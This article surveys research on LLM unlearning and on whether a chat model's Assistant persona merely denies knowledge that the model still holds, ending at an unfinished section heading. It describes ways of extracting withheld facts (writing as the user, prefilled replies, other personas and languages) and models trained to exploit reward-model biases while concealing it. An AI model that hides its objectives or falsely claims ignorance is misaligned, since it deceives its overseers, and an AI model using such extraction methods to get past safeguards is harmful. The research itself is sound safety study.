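# Knowledge an AI Assistant Denies but Produces Under Other Personas

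## What it means for a model to know something and deny it

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and most people use one as a chat assistant. Developers sometimes train such a model to keep certain material out of its answers because the material is dangerous, private, copyrighted or forbidden by a government. When a user asks about that material, the assistant often replies that it has no information. The same model may supply the information when it writes as a fictional character, answers in another language or is asked in different words. Researchers disagree over whether the training destroyed the knowledge, blocked it, or only taught the assistant character to withhold it.

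*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, October 2023) describes a much-tested attempt to make Llama-2-7B, a chat model Meta had released openly, forget the Harry Potter novels. Meta had used more than 184,000 hours of processor time to train the model. The two Microsoft researchers claimed that about one more hour had "effectively" erased its ability to produce or recall anything related to the books.

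### Making a model forget Harry Potter

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token a score, and the scores determine how probable each candidate is. Eldan and Russinovich explain why a model can't easily be made to forget the Harry Potter books by running training backwards, which penalises it whenever it predicts the books' next word correctly. Penalising "Harry" after the words "Hello. My name is" would damage the model's understanding of introductions without removing its knowledge of the novels. Making "Ron" less likely in a sentence about Harry's best friends would just make "Hermione" more likely. They instead wanted a harmless substitute for each token, the one that a model never trained on the books would have predicted, and they estimated it by combining two sources.

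One was a copy of the model that they trained further on the novels (2.1 million tokens) and on a million tokens of synthetic discussion about them. Tokens whose scores rose in this reinforced copy were likely to be the ones that came from the books. The other was a dictionary. GPT-4, a larger model from OpenAI, listed about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the series and proposed a bland replacement for each, so that Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy" and Quidditch became "Skyball". The original model then processed the translated text, and its predictions there served as a first guess at what an ignorant model would write. With the scores from each step written as a word, the combination is

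generic = translated − α × max(0, reinforced − translated)

where α, which they set to 5, controls how hard the formula pushes down whatever the reinforced copy favours. The highest-scoring token became the new training target. Finally they trained the model on the original prose with these substitute targets, for roughly 150 small updates. A passage that mentions Hermione and Ron now taught the model to continue with "Jack" where the novel has "Harry". What they wanted to cut was the link between Harry Potter and magic, since merely swapping his name for another would have left the story in place under a new label.

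By Eldan and Russinovich's own measures, the method worked. They scored the model's completions of 300 prompts for names and themes from the books, and this familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on seven general tests dropped by no more than 0.026. When asked who Harry Potter is, the new model described him as a British actor, writer and director. It described his two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon. But Eldan and Russinovich also reported some leaks. The model still completed a sentence with "Mudblood", the novels' insult for wizards of non-magical parentage, and it listed a "Hogwarts School for Magic" among famous fictional schools, crediting it to a "Harry Hex" series. They judged that no such leak went beyond what a reader could find on Wikipedia, but warned that their tests might miss cleverer ways of extracting information, and released the model so that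 others could try.

In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) asked the model ten plain questions on a home computer, and two of the replies named Harry Potter. One correctly defined a muggle as a person without magic in the Harry Potter books, but named Terry Pratchett as the author. Another reply described the villain as a video game character called "Voldemar Grunther". In a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, he added that the model had answered his first few questions well. The experiment was small, but the claim he was testing was sweeping enough for a few counterexamples to matter.

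Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested more systematically in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. The altered model's familiarity score stayed well below the original's, 77 per cent lower under the basic test. But the two models scored nearly the same on trivia questions about the books, and the altered one did somewhat better on short-answer trivia. This is probably because the familiarity score measures how much a model writes in Potter vocabulary, the habit Eldan and Russinovich had trained away, while trivia questions test whether it can give the fact. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) likewise found that the model could still answer multiple-choice questions about the series. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) examined the probabilities the model gave to different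 answers. The training had made correct answers less likely, but they remained clearly more likely than wrong ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues also got correct answers in Russian, although Lynch and colleagues had found that the altered model still scored below the original on familiarity in Russian and Spanish.

### The model and the Assistant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, including novels, forum threads, textbooks and interviews. It acquires most of its facts there, along with the styles of many kinds of writers. In post-training, developers train it on narrower material, much of it conversations in which a user asks something and an assistant replies well. These conversations are written in the chat format, which uses markers to show where each turn begins and ends. The Assistant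 is the character whose turns the model learns to write.

The model and the Assistant are therefore different things. The model is a network with billions of numerical settings, called weights. The Assistant is one speaker the model writes lines for. Others include a smuggler in a short story, a witness in a court transcript, and the user, whose next message the model can also write. A persona is any such speaker, including the Assistant.

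Developers teach most refusals during post-training, on the Assistant's turns. The model learns the facts earlier, from other people's writing, so it could learn that the Assistant does not discuss a subject without learning anything about what another character, such as a smuggler, would say. Eldan and Russinovich, by contrast, trained on the text of the novels and on articles and discussions about them, and nothing in their procedure singled out the Assistant.

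### Four replies that look alike

A user who fails to get a fact from a chat model may have received any of four things.

When a model refuses, it declines to give information but doesn't claim to lack it. Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed Llama-2-7B-chat, before the conversation, not to give famous quotations. When they asked for one, the model apologised and cited its rules. The instruction did not change the model's weights, and an automated search could still find short additions to the question that made the model produce the same quotation. These additions were hardly longer than those that worked without the instruction.

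A model that denies knowing something claims that it lacks the information. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) studies instructions and filters as substitutes for retraining. It prints replies in which Llama-2-chat says it has never heard of Hagrid and his magical creatures, with stage directions for nervous blinking, and counts them as successful unlearning. Shostack similarly asked GPT-4 to act like a model trained to forget the Harry Potter novels. GPT-4 replied that it had no information about "He Who Shall Not Be Named" and, in the same sentence, placed that character in the Harry Potter series.

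A model can also deny knowledge by giving a false answer. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports several from the Harry Potter model, including that Michael Morpurgo wrote the series and, when the question was worded differently, that no such series exists. False answers can still reveal a good deal of knowledge. One reply wrongly attributed muggles to Terry Pratchett but defined the word correctly, which a model with no trace of the novels would have been unlikely to do.

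A model that says "I don't know" may be honestly reporting ignorance or denying knowledge it has stored, and a reader can't tell which from the wording alone. If someone invents a novelist and asks an ordinary model about her father's job, "I don't know" is a true answer.

Whether a model gives false answers or claims ignorance depends heavily on the targets its trainers chose. Eldan and Russinovich trained towards plausible generic text, so their model mostly gives false answers and seldom claims ignorance. Developers who train on "I don't know" get denials. When an instruction alone produces the reply, the reply is almost no evidence about what the model has stored. *I'm not familiar with the name Harry Potter* found that simple prompting achieves unlearning results comparable to those of further training, so a model can score well on such tests even if its weights haven't changed.

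### What counts as knowing

A usable definition for these cases is that a model knows a fact if it can produce it correctly across many ways of asking, such as rewording the question, translating it, making it multiple choice, or having the model answer as another speaker. A single success or failure is weak evidence either way. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that completes a sentence about the capital of Germany with Berlin, but completes a rewording of the same sentence with Hamburg. Much of the research it reviews nonetheless treated one correct completion as enough to show that a model knew a fact.

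They set out five philosophical accounts of knowledge and translate each into a test. The strictest requires the model to accept the fact, everything that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it. They tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed this and that platypuses have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the strict account the model does not know that they are. A looser account, from the philosopher J. L. Austin, requires only that the belief support correct predictions on relevant matters most of the time, and the model passes that test. Two other accounts concern the source of the answer. One requires the believer to have a justification, and the other requires the believer to have reached the truth by aiming at it and not by luck.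 The remaining account holds that knowledge has no simpler parts. In its crudest translation, a model knows whatever it outputs, and both professions mostly rejected it.

The working definition is closest to Austin's, and philosophers may well object to it. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 60 per cent disagreed with Austin's account, though the team suspects that the word "useful" in its questionnaire put some of them off. Asked whether language models know things today, 54 per cent of the philosophers answered no and 11 per cent yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, 31 per cent to 34. The question of denials doesn't require settling much of this. A developer who wants to remove a toxin recipe from a model cares whether users can still get it out, even if the model never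 met the conditions for justified belief. But the requirement about luck matters, because a lucky guess can look just like a recovered fact.

Another objection is that defining knowledge by what a model produces leaves out knowledge it never produces. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of hidden factual knowledge, reports that models consistently encode more facts than they express. It describes an extreme case in which a model identifies the right answer perfectly by an internal measure yet is very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated attempts, although no one had trained it to withhold that answer. The working definition is therefore useful for crediting a model with a fact, but it is not a reliable way to show that the fact is absent, because a model can fail to produce a fact it encodes even under patient questioning.

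### Unlearning and two ways of testing it

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. The forget set is the texts or questions whose content this training is meant to erase. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) state the aim mathematically. Unlearning should minimize the distance D(p, q), where p is the model's output distribution after unlearning and q is the output distribution of a model trained from the start without the forget set. To keep this distance small, the model must reveal as little of the forget set as possible and keep everything else.

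The formula covers only outputs, so a model could in principle match q while its weights still hold the forbidden material. Ren and colleagues therefore classify methods by intent, separating those meant to remove the knowledge from those meant only to keep it from showing. They put training on "I don't know" in the second group. However, they cite growing evidence that methods designed to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it.

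Two tests recur throughout this literature. One is TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for language models. It uses facts that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training. For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while keeping the rest. Inventing the facts lets the experimenters control where the model's knowledge came from, provided that the details can't be guessed. In a first draft with 50 authors, they could be. Most birth years fell in the 1970s, especially 1975, and book titles often used words like "echoes" and "whispers". The team then fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance, so that a model could not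 get the answers by imitating GPT-4's habits.

TOFU's central measure is the truth ratio. For each question it takes several wrong answers and a rewording of the right one, and compares how probable the model finds them:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers ÷ probability of the reworded right answer

with every probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A low ratio means that the model still leans towards the truth, whatever it writes in its reply. The designers then compare these ratios statistically with those of models that never saw the forget set. The measure exists because plain replies mislead. When Schwarzschild and colleagues unlearned part of TOFU from a small model called Phi-1.5, it stopped giving any of the target answers word for word after only 16 updates, although a more sensitive test of theirs still found a considerable part of the material. Maini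 and colleagues raise two worries of their own that bear directly on denials: a model may simply abstain whenever a certain person comes up, and forgetting may hold for one phrasing of a question and fail for another. None of the four unlearning methods they tried was effective by their standard.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers knowledge that someone would actually want removed from a model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and the published version has 3,668 four-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. The experts who wrote them asked about precursors to hazardous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics, because openly dangerous questions would have helped attackers. Blind guessing scores about 25 per cent. Successful unlearning should lower a model's score towards that figure without lowering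 its scores in general biology or computing.

Li and colleagues infer that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, and that an unlearned model stays safe even if a user gets past its refusals. Both inferences are sound if unlearning has removed the knowledge, but if it has only blocked the knowledge, the low score measures how well the block works on four-choice questions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods and benchmarks available by mid-2026 and concludes that TOFU and WMDP measure suppression well but cannot certify removal. None of the methods reviewed achieved forgetting in the strict sense.

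### How far the block extends

Removal, suppression and persona-bound refusal can all be read as answers to one question: for how many speakers is the knowledge out of reach?

On the removal view it is out of reach for all of them, because the weights no longer hold it. A smuggler in a story has nothing to draw on that the Assistant lacks. On the suppression view the weights hold the knowledge, but training keeps it out of the output, and it does so for every speaker under ordinary questioning. Persona-bound refusal is a narrow form of suppression. The model has learned that the Assistant does not talk about a certain subject, as part of how that character behaves, and the habit need not extend to anyone else. (The name covers denials too, when the Assistant has learned to claim ignorance instead of openly declining.)

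Shankar and colleagues instead divide the field by the depth of the change, which may affect only behaviour, reach the model's internal representations, or amount to strict forgetting. The depth of a change does not determine how many personas it affects. A change to behaviour alone could in principle keep every persona from stating the knowledge, for instance if training lowered the probability of certain words wherever they might occur.

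The table lists the results to expect under each explanation. The last column assumes that the model has been trained briefly on related text and that a tester then asks it about facts that were not in that text.

| Explanation | The Assistant, asked plainly | Another persona | Another language | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Denies, or answers no better than a guess | No better than the Assistant | No better than a guess | Untaught facts stay missing; taught ones return no faster than a new learner would acquire them |
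| Suppression for every speaker | Denies, refuses or answers falsely | Also fails when asked normally | May fail or succeed, depending on how far the block spread in training | Facts return quickly, including some that the retraining text left out |
| Persona-bound refusal | Denies or refuses | Answers correctly | The Assistant probably still withholds; other speakers answer | Facts return quickly once the Assistant's habit changes |

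The first column, which is the one most users see, does not distinguish between the explanations. Only the column on personas separates persona-bound refusal from wider suppression. Success in another language is evidence against removal, but it does not show which kind of suppression is present, since a block trained on English text might fail to reach Russian for reasons unrelated to persona. The explanations can also combine. For example, training could remove the fine detail of a novel, block its main characters under every persona, and leave one stray word untouched.

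### What a recovery proves and what a failure leaves open

A recovery occurs when a model correctly produces knowledge that it had denied or was said to have lost. A single recovery refutes the claim of complete removal if the fact is specific enough that a guess would rarely be right, and if neither the question nor any retraining supplied it. Shostack excluded one of his ten results because he had asked for a definition of "mudblood" and had called it a slur, and a model that had forgotten the books entirely could have built a passable answer from those two hints. Eldan and Russinovich likewise gave completions that looked like lucky guesses no weight in their familiarity score.

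Even a sound recovery shows only that the model retained the fact recovered. The correct definition of "muggle" refutes the claim that nothing of Harry Potter was left, but it does not show that the model could still recite a chapter. Eldan and Russinovich had conceded from the start that some remnants were left, and suspected that these came from other material about the series, which their forget set did not cover.

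Failed attempts are weaker evidence, because a tester can try only some of the endless ways of asking. Shostack asked the model the same question about muggles twice. The first reply mentioned a nonexistent "harry harris series", and the second named Harry Potter. If he had asked only once, he would have recorded a near miss. Maini and colleagues cite a stronger result by Thudi and colleagues (2022), that in certain settings an auditor cannot establish unlearning even with the full record of the training.

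A failure to elicit knowledge is stronger evidence that the knowledge is absent when the method would probably have elicited it if it were there. If a tester initially thinks the knowledge is equally likely to be stored or removed, and the method would bring out stored knowledge 60 times in 100, a failure lowers the probability of storage from 50 per cent to about 29. If the method would work only 5 times in 100, a failure lowers it to about 49 per cent. A plain question to an Assistant that has learned to deny the subject is also unlikely to bring out stored knowledge, so a denial is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

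## The view that only the Assistant character denies the knowledge

The characters a language model writes don't all know the same things. If a user asks a capable chat model to play Charles Darwin and then brings up DNA, a faithful Darwin will say he has never heard of it. The model still knows molecular biology, since it can explain DNA as soon as the role-play stops. Darwin's ignorance is part of how the model writes Darwin. People who think that only the Assistant withholds the knowledge explain the Assistant's denials in the same way.

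This idea predates most of the experiments on it. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus described a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as things it simulates. In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan and colleagues (2023) recommended describing a chatbot as playing a part. Words such as "knows" and "lies" then apply to the character, so using them doesn't imply that the underlying network has a human mind. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) restates this idea in statistical terms, describing a pre-trained model as averaging over the many characters who might be speaking.

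### How one character could learn to withhold

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, named the idea and made it more definite. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and do not claim the idea is original. In their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, by adjusting its personality, beliefs and goals. Someone who uses an AI assistant is mainly interacting with that character.

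They also propose a rule for predicting what a model will learn from an example message and reply. Training should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that message. The rule accounts for some odd results. For example, models that researchers trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks later expressed a desire to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training also made the Assistant more malicious.

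Suppose a developer rewards the Assistant for saying that it has no information about a certain poison. A character who says this might be ignorant, discreet or dishonest. (Marks and colleagues expect untruthful claims of ignorance to make the Assistant more willing to lie, so they would prefer it to answer "I can't say" rather than "I don't know".) In all three cases, the model learns something about the Assistant that may not apply to other characters, such as a chemist in a thriller. The model also doesn't need any new abilities to comply. Marks and colleagues quote a short story by a Claude model that had only been through pre-training, in which a man named David hides from an ex-colleague that he wants the job she is applying for. A model that can write David can also write an Assistant with a secret, and they think that training tends to reuse existing machinery when it can.

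An appendix gives the example of a pre-trained model that can write as two characters: Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write a lying Alice, who remembers the Games but pretends not to. Or it might write Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case every character is honest but the user is still misled. Either way, the model keeps its knowledge of the Games. Further questions could in principle distinguish the two cases, because Bob, while he is answering, should also know nothing about other events since 2020.

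In discussing mistakes, Marks and colleagues raise the problem of telling whether an ignorant character has an ignorant author. If someone in a story states that water boils at 50°C, the writer may have meant the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. Readers can't tell which from that sentence alone, but the writer's other characters can help. If a physicist in the next chapter gives the right figure, the writer knew it and only the first character was mistaken. The equivalent test for a chat model is to have it write as a character other than the Assistant.

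There is some evidence that a model can attach a habit to one named character. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote German. That result makes it plausible that a model could learn to refuse only as one persona, but the researchers had put the name Pangolin in every sentence. In ordinary chat training, only the markers that open the Assistant's turn identify the character, and the model could apply what it learns to other characters too.

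### Letting the model write the user's next message

A chat model can also write as the user, because it has processed users' messages throughout its training. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) included this approach in a test of methods for uncovering an aim that the team had given a model. The model had learned of a set of invented biases in its reward model, a program that scores answers during training in place of human raters, and it exploited them in its answers. The team had also trained it not to admit to doing so. When the team had it write the user's side of the conversation, it disclosed what it had concealed as the Assistant.

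In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) state the hypothesis behind this method: training a model to keep a secret may mainly affect the Assistant and may not apply when the model writes as a user. They tested this by planting three kinds of secret in models, so they knew the right answers.

In the Taboo setting, the Assistant plays a guessing game about a single word. Cywiński and colleagues trained a separate version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, for each of the words "gold", "moon" and "flag". Each version was trained on 300 conversations in which the Assistant gives hints. None of these conversations contained the word, so the model had to infer it. Another 150 examples taught the Assistant to decline when a user demanded the answer.

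The second secret was the user's gender, again in Gemma 2 9B. The team wrote 500 replies that made sense only if the user was a woman or, for a twin model, only if the user was a man. One reply gives the recommended iron intake "for most women aged 19-50" to a user who has not said she is a woman. Another 150 examples taught the Assistant to say that it cannot determine a user's gender. When asked directly, the trained model denied having any information about the user's gender, even though it tailored its health advice to a woman.

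For the third, the team used Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta. The user's message contains a second instruction, such as to reply in the style of a telegram, written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as an unreadable string of characters. The team trained the model on about 43,000 examples to follow these instructions and on 5,000 to never disclose them.

Before looking for the secrets, Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned them. On questions that required the hidden fact, each model did about as well as an untrained version that had been given the fact outright. They then used a smaller model as an auditor, which received a direct question about the secret, the reply, and the output of the method being tested, and had to guess the secret. For the word and the gender, the table shows the percentage of correct guesses; random guessing would get the gender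 right half the time. For the encoded instruction, the auditor made five guesses, and the table shows a similarity score out of 100 for the best one.

| What the auditor received from Cywiński and colleagues' models | Taboo word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question and the Assistant's reply | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The same, plus a message the model wrote as the user | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
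| The same, plus an Assistant reply whose opening words the tester supplied | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| The same, plus the most useful reading of the model's internal activity | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |

The results in the gender column match what the persona view predicts. The auditor did no better than chance with the Assistant's own replies, but was almost always right with a message written as the user. The encoded instruction supports the view less than its score suggests, because that secret is in the prompt and Llama could already partly decode Base64 before the experiment. A persona that decodes the string is reading the secret from the prompt, rather than revealing knowledge in the weights that the Assistant withheld.

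A more serious difficulty is that the Assistant disclosed almost as much as the user did once the tester had written the start of its reply. The tester also supplied the start of the user's message, so the experiment can't show how much of the recovery came from writing as someone else and how much from the supplied opening. Marks and colleagues explain the opening's effect in a way that is consistent with the persona view. They argue that after a cooperative opening, the model continues the reply as a cooperative Assistant would. Not every disturbance worked, though. Adding random noise to the model's internal activity brought the auditor to only 57 per cent on gender, and showing the model many earlier conversations in which an assistant betrays secrets brought it to 56.

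The results in the Taboo column are evidence against this view. The model had certainly learned the word, since the auditor could guess it from the reply 42 per cent of the time when users simply asked for hints, and about 85 per cent of the time with help from the model's internal activity. Yet the model hardly ever wrote the word, either as the Assistant or as the user. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed that one English token. Their methods worked notably better when combined with asking for the word in another language.

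So the model had learned to avoid the word "gold" for every speaker who used English. The two Gemma models probably differ because of what their training replies had to contain. A model that must never write "gold" can fit every training example by making the word improbable everywhere. The gender model couldn't do this because its training replies mentioned women and menstruation, so it had to learn something subtler about when to withhold information. If this is right, developers who train a model to avoid a few distinctive names should expect other personas to avoid them too, while those who train it to avoid a topic it must still draw on should expect the avoidance to be more confined to the Assistant.

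All three secrets came from a single round of training on example replies, and Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets acquired over several stages of training may be harder to elicit. Developers' own restrictions, such as the censorship in some Chinese models, may be among these harder cases. Still, the experiment shows that training can produce an Assistant that acts on a fact but denies knowing it, while the same model will state the fact when it writes as the user.

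### Giving the model a second character

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) built the more candid speaker themselves. They worked with an open copy of the model from the 2025 audit, based on Llama 3.3 70B, whose makers had trained it to exploit the invented biases and never confess. They added an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user can switch on and off. The Assistant first answers as usual with the adapter off. The researchers then switch the adapter on and insert a special marker and a line inviting a review, and the model writes a first-person assessment of the answer that ends in a verdict of pass or fail.

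To create the adapter's training data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks, each with two sets of background instructions. One set was neutral, and the other was likely to lead a model to misbehave, for example by telling it not to upset a user whose essay it was marking. The target model answered each task under one of the two sets. Claude, which had access to the instructions behind each answer, then wrote the review that the second character should have given. None of this material mentioned the planted biases.

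The main test used a mixture in which half the answers exploited a planted bias and half were clean. Before the training, the audited model admitted to none of the affected answers. The best version of the second character flagged 96.6 per cent of them and passed 95.3 per cent of the clean ones, so it had not simply learned to flag everything. An untouched Llama 3.3 70B, given the same answers, flagged 46.1 per cent of the affected ones and passed 98.3 per cent of the clean ones. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and report the best of several wordings of the invitation, so the scores are uncertain by a few points, but the gap is far too large for this to explain.

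The untouched model is the most informative part of this comparison because its 46.1 per cent measures how much an attentive reader can catch without inside knowledge. For example, one bias led the audited model to insert countries' populations in brackets where nobody needed them, and a reader who knew nothing about reward models could notice that this was odd. Without this baseline, we would attribute all of the second character's catches to inside knowledge, including those that anybody might have made.

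However, the second character had both learned of the biases and practised writing critical reviews, while the untouched model had done neither. Part of the 50-point gap could come from the practice. The comparison doesn't include an otherwise untouched Llama with the same adapter training, which would have shown how large that part is.

Dietz and colleagues also worry about shortcuts. The second character could have learned to predict what Claude would write, or to infer misconduct from the instructions and the visible answer, without using anything the Assistant had hidden. They estimated the effect of shortcuts in a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, by mismatching the background instructions and the answers. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points when the model had trained on its own answers, but by only 4.5 when it had trained on answers by Qwen3 14B, whose reasons it could not remember. They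 attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning, which makes shortcuts and self-knowledge about equally important, though they call the split approximate.

That estimate concerns whether a model can report why it wrote something. Testing a denial is simpler, because it only requires finding out whether the model holds a fact that the Assistant claims not to have. For this, the written reviews are better evidence than the scores. They often named the exact bias, and many cited the fictional Oxford study in which the audited model had learned of it. The researchers also switched the second character on in an empty conversation, where it had no answer to examine for clues. Asked in general terms about its behaviour in other languages, it replied that it asked users for tips in German and paid excessive compliments in Chinese. The adapter's training could not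 have supplied these details, so they must have come from the weights that the Assistant was also using when it made its denials.

Confessions need checking against a known truth. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested a related method, in which developers train one adapter on many models with planted behaviours and then attach it to new models. The method found some behaviours reliably, but in more than 95 per cent of the cases where it missed the real behaviour, it described one that the model didn't have.

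Split personality training is strong evidence that the knowledge was there all along, but it is less clear that the Assistant alone was withholding it. Dietz and colleagues also gave the audited model their invitations with the adapter switched off. Some of these invitations announced, in the first person, that the speaker's personality had changed and was now free of its training. The model still admitted to nothing. A supporter of the persona view can answer that such a line still sounds like the Assistant because it directly follows the Assistant's own answer. But the model made the admission only with new weights, which might equally have weakened a block that covered every speaker.

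### How separate the Assistant is inside the model

For only the Assistant to deny the knowledge, it must be distinct enough from the other characters to have habits they don't share. Marks and colleagues report observations for and against this. Outside the chat format, a post-trained model mostly writes like a pre-trained one. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the markers of a conversation, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file.

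Marks and colleagues' coin-flip experiment is evidence against this view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a message in which a user tossed a coin to decide whether to give the Assistant a probability exercise or a request to help poison a city's water supply. Writing as the user, the model had the coin land on the harmless task in 88 per cent of completions and on the harmful one in 1 per cent, and the rest named neither. Across 50 variants it consistently favoured the task that the Assistant prefers, while the version that had only been pre-trained treated the two outcomes as about equally likely. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user, the same persona that revealed the secrets of Cywiński and colleagues' models. Marks and colleagues call this persona leakage, and they report that refusals of some extremely harmful content also persist outside the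 Assistant's turns.

They don't regard such findings as a refutation. In one version of their account, the model is like an operating system that runs characters, and training may add a filter on all of its output, which would silence every character equally. Someone can therefore accept the persona selection model and still think that a particular denial extends to all characters. If post-training mainly refines one character, refusals are likely to be specific to that character, but any given fact could be an exception.

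Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant in models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, they had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same questions in up to 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and leviathan. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The ordinary Assistant was only 3 per cent of the way in from the evaluators' end. The Assistant Axis is a closely related direction, which runs from the average role to the Assistant.

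This supports the persona view for two reasons. First, in Gemma 2, the one model whose pre-trained version Lu and colleagues could examine, nearly the same directions were present before post-training, so the Assistant appears to occupy a place among characters the model had already learned. Second, changing a model's position along the axis changed its behaviour. When the team pushed activations away from the Assistant's end, the models became more willing to inhabit other roles completely. When it kept activations within the Assistant's usual range, the models better resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards by assigning them another character. How readily a model withholds information therefore depends in part on how closely it currently resembles the Assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to that region. However, they studied behaviour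 and did not test whether a model playing another role could state facts that the Assistant claims not to know.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) complicate the idea that any speaker other than the Assistant will produce the knowledge. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B and broke its activations into features, components that often correspond to a recognisable trait or topic. The model answered emotional messages as itself or as one of four assigned personas: a janitor at a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. In a third setting, it wrote stories about characters with similar emotions.

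The assigned personas kept many of the Assistant's features. A feature that makes the model validate a user's feelings was active in at least 99.5 per cent of replies, whether the speaker was the Assistant, the robot or the dog. A feature for being an artificial intelligence was active in 47 to 99 per cent of the personas' replies. Excluding that feature, those for the Assistant's traits and identity were active at most 2.2 per cent of the time in the stories. At the three network depths examined, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 of the selected features with the assigned personas, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories.

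On this evidence, a user who tells a chat model to be a janitor gets the Assistant playing a janitor, and that role might well keep the Assistant's habit of withholding. A janitor in a story the model writes shares much less with the Assistant and should be freer to talk. If denials are tied to the Assistant persona, they should weaken gradually as characters become less like the Assistant, and a tester who tries only an assigned role could wrongly conclude that the model withholds the knowledge whichever character is speaking.

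This is a prediction, because none of the prompts asked for knowledge that the Assistant withholds. Danilov and colleagues wanted to know what sets the speakers apart, so they discarded features that were about equally active in all settings. If training had installed a filter that acts on every speaker alike, they would have discarded it too.

A result from G. also suggests that the Assistant remains active in the background when another character speaks. G. had Llama 3.1 70B adopt various personas and judge whether it had written a given sentence. For the most distinctive personas, such as the pirate and the dragon, the best predictor of the judgment was how surprising the text was to that persona compared with the Assistant. G. also tried 22 other characters in the Assistant's place, and the Assistant ranked among the three best comparisons for seven of the eight most distinctive personas.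 This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the pirate's judgment relies on the Assistant, but it gives no support to the idea that the Assistant switches off when another character speaks.

### Making a model forget one role on purpose

In *From Facts to Personas*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to play 15 roles, then tried to erase the style and knowledge of two while preserving the other 13. Their first attempt used a standard design that adds several small sets of weights, called experts, to the model. The model used the experts in much the same way across roles, although the team had hoped it would rely on different experts for different roles. Forcing it to use any single expert hardly affected its performance.

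Unlearning on top of this arrangement badly damaged the roles it was meant to preserve. With Llama 3 8B, the simplest method, which runs training backwards on the unwanted roles, cut the knowledge score of the 13 other roles from 7.82 out of 10 to zero. Zeng and colleagues then changed the design to give the model an explicit signal for which role it was playing, reward it for sending different roles to different experts, and penalise experts for learning similar things. Unlearning could then concentrate on the experts that served the two unwanted roles, and they report that it left the others largely intact.

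The failure of the standard design is evidence against a simple form of the persona view, in which each character has separate knowledge and training can block access to one character's knowledge without affecting the others. But refusal can still be tied to a persona if the characters share a single store of facts, as Alice and a better-informed Bob would, and differ only in what they are willing to say. Zeng and colleagues' scores can't distinguish this reticence from forgetting, because they measure how convincingly the model plays a role, including how well it shows the role's knowledge. If the model can no longer play Darwin, his knowledge score will fall even if the Assistant can still describe the voyage of the Beagle.

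## The view that the knowledge is stored but blocked for every speaker

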